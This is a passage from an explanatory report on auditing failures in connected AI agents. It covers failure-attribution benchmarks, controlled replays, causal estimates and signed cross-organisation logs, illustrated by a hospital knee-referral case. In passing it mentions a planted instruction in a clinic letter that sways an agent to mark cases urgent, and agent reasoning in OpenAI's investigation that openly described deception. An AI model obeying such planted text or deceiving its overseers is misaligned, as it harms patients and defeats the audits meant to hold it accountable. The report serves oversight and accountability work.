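| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 reads the whole record | Who&When | 62.5% | 17.9% |
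| Deng and colleagues | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Part of Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | ReCast | Who&When | Not reported | 41.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | ReCast | Who&When Pro | Not reported | 91.4% |

The results on Who&When Pro probably overstate how accurate a real audit would be. *Who&When Pro* creates each failure by replaying the successful start of a run exactly and then inserting a fault, so the cause is known. ReCast was also trained on other runs from that benchmark. On two parts of Chen and colleagues' benchmark, which contains failures that arose naturally, ReCast found the right step only 36% and 27% of the time. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

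Naagarajan and Streif found that a high score can also reflect how people labelled the failures. In three sets of simulated customer service runs, always naming the last step as the faulty one was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of those agents had given up, and the benchmark counted the step where they stopped as the fault.

Experts also disagree about which step is at fault. Chen and colleagues had people label the failures independently before settling disagreements. The labelers' agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows several reasonable answers for the same failure.

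Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the cause. Suppose the hospital adds an agent to check each referral against the scan report, and it fails to catch the wrong-knee error. Under Deng and colleagues' definition, the records agent is at fault because it made the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure, while under Chen and colleagues' definition, the checking agent is at fault because the mistake was recoverable until the agent responsible for catching it failed to. The hospital should fix both agents, but if a contract makes the responsible supplier pay, the choice of definition could determine which supplier that is.

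With these error rates, investigators can use a model's verdict to decide where to look first, but not to settle a dispute. Even DeFA named the wrong agent in more than a quarter of the Who&When runs.

### Explanations and replays

An auditor could ask the records agent why it wrote "left knee", but the answer would be weak evidence. The model would generate it from whatever records it was given, without access to the computation that produced the original words, so it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the mistake. If its context still contains a planted instruction, that may also influence the explanation.

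Reasoning that the agent wrote before acting is more useful, and in OpenAI's investigation it included open descriptions of deception. But it is incomplete evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their records because its form varies between suppliers, it raises privacy concerns, and contracts may forbid logging it. An auditor can still check details in an explanation against the log. If the agent mentions an old letter about the patient's left knee, the log should show whether that letter was in its context.

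Rerunning the whole task may not reproduce the mistake. Jin and colleagues note that the same agents can produce very different records on the same task, because models choose their words partly at random. The supplier may also have changed the model since, and the surgeon's calendar has probably changed too.

A controlled replay removes some of this variation. The hospital could test the effect of the faulty summary as follows:

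1. It rebuilds the system in a sandbox, with the original model versions and with simulated services that cannot make real bookings.
2. It restores the recorded messages and tool results up to the point just after the records agent wrote "left knee".
3. It lets the agents continue 20 times and counts how often they request surgery on the left knee.
4. It changes the summary to "right knee", leaves everything else the same and runs another 20 trials.

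If the wrong request appears in 19 of the first 20 trials and none of the second 20, the summary almost certainly caused the difference. Based on the second 20 trials, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the corrected summary would lead to a wrong request less than 14% of the time.

Sometimes replay gives only a probability. Suppose the referral agent marks a case urgent in 60% of trials when a clinic's letter contains a planted instruction, and in 15% when it doesn't. If P₁ and P₀ are these two rates, the chance that the instruction caused a particular urgent marking is

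(P₁ − P₀) / P₁ = (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.60 = 75%

This assumes that the instruction never stops the agent from marking a case urgent. The remaining 25% is the chance that the agent would have marked the case urgent without the instruction.

Changing one step at a time can also mislead. If two agents independently misread the scan report and either error is enough to produce the wrong booking, correcting only one leaves the booking wrong, so neither error appears to have caused it. The hospital would also need to correct both errors together. Both agents are most likely to misread the report when they use the same model.

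Researchers use replay to create labelled examples and to check suspected causes. *AgenTracer* combines replay with deliberately inserted faults to identify which step made a run fail. In Chen and colleagues' tests, letting an AI investigator rerun the system improved the investigator's accuracy at finding the right step only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%.

Some failures have no single step that caused them. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer service runs by one model and looked for an action that made success impossible. They found one in only 66 runs. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the task. The share varies widely, reaching 87% for GPT-4.1 in a set of telecom support tasks. If the referral agent never sends an urgent request, an audit may be able to show when it stopped working on the case but not identify one wrong action.

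### Logs that belong to two organisations

The hospital and the insurer each hold their own agents' records. The hospital can replay its side of the knee referral, but only the insurer can test whether its agent would have questioned a different request. If their contract doesn't give auditors access to the insurer's side, the auditors may have to stop where the message left the hospital.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes that the organisation receiving a request keep a signed log of the actions it allows. Each entry names the requesting agent, the model, the time and the tool, but contains only a hash of the request's details. If the hospital later produces the request it sent, an auditor can hash it and check that the result matches the hash in the insurer's entry. Unless someone has stolen the insurer's signing key, the insurer cannot plausibly deny making the entry.

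A hash doesn't hide a short message well. The referral form described earlier has 8 departments, 4 levels of urgency and 30 dates, so there are only 960 possible combinations. Anyone who obtained a hash of those fields could hash all 960 and see which one matched. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random value to each form before hashing it and keeping that value secret until an audit.

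The logs, like a central monitor, accumulate restricted data. To find the cause of an error, an auditor needs the full text that each agent received, so the records agent's log will eventually contain copies of many psychiatric notes. Bindschaedler and colleagues separate the hash chain from the contents, which they encrypt with a different key for each action. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand receives only three keys. But a court that compels the hospital to hand over the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

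*aiAuthZ* can erase the encrypted contents of log entries after a set period without breaking the chain, because the hashes cover a digest of the contents rather than the encrypted contents themselves. An auditor could then still prove that the records agent opened a file at 09:58, but could no longer establish what the agent had read. The hospital has to choose a period that is long enough for patients and insurers to discover mistakes and that meets any legal minimum.

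If each organisation refuses to show the other its full logs, both could let a neutral auditor read them. Less intrusively, each could investigate its own side and share only its findings about T-4417. The hospital could disclose that the summary named the wrong knee without sending the patient's file, but the insurer would have to trust the hospital's investigator. On a classified network, even a neutral auditor would require the right clearance and a need to know.

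Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who will be accountable, rather than relying on an investigation to identify a single culprit. The hospital and the insurer could agree, for example, that the hospital is responsible for errors in the forms it sends, and the insurer for approving a form that contradicts its own records. They should also agree on a shared identifier, synchronised clocks, how long to keep logs and how quickly to produce them. Common technical standards are still unsettled. In February, Booth and colleagues at NIST were asking how agents could keep tamper-proof records and how to link agents' actions to human authorisation.

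It is unclear whether anyone has published an independent audit of connected agents working in a hospital, bank or classified network. Zhao's email case and the lending case are invented. The most detailed public accounts of real incidents come from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. These accounts mainly concern the organisations' own tests, and each organisation investigated itself. Hospitals and intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep inspection results confidential, so unpublished audits may exist.
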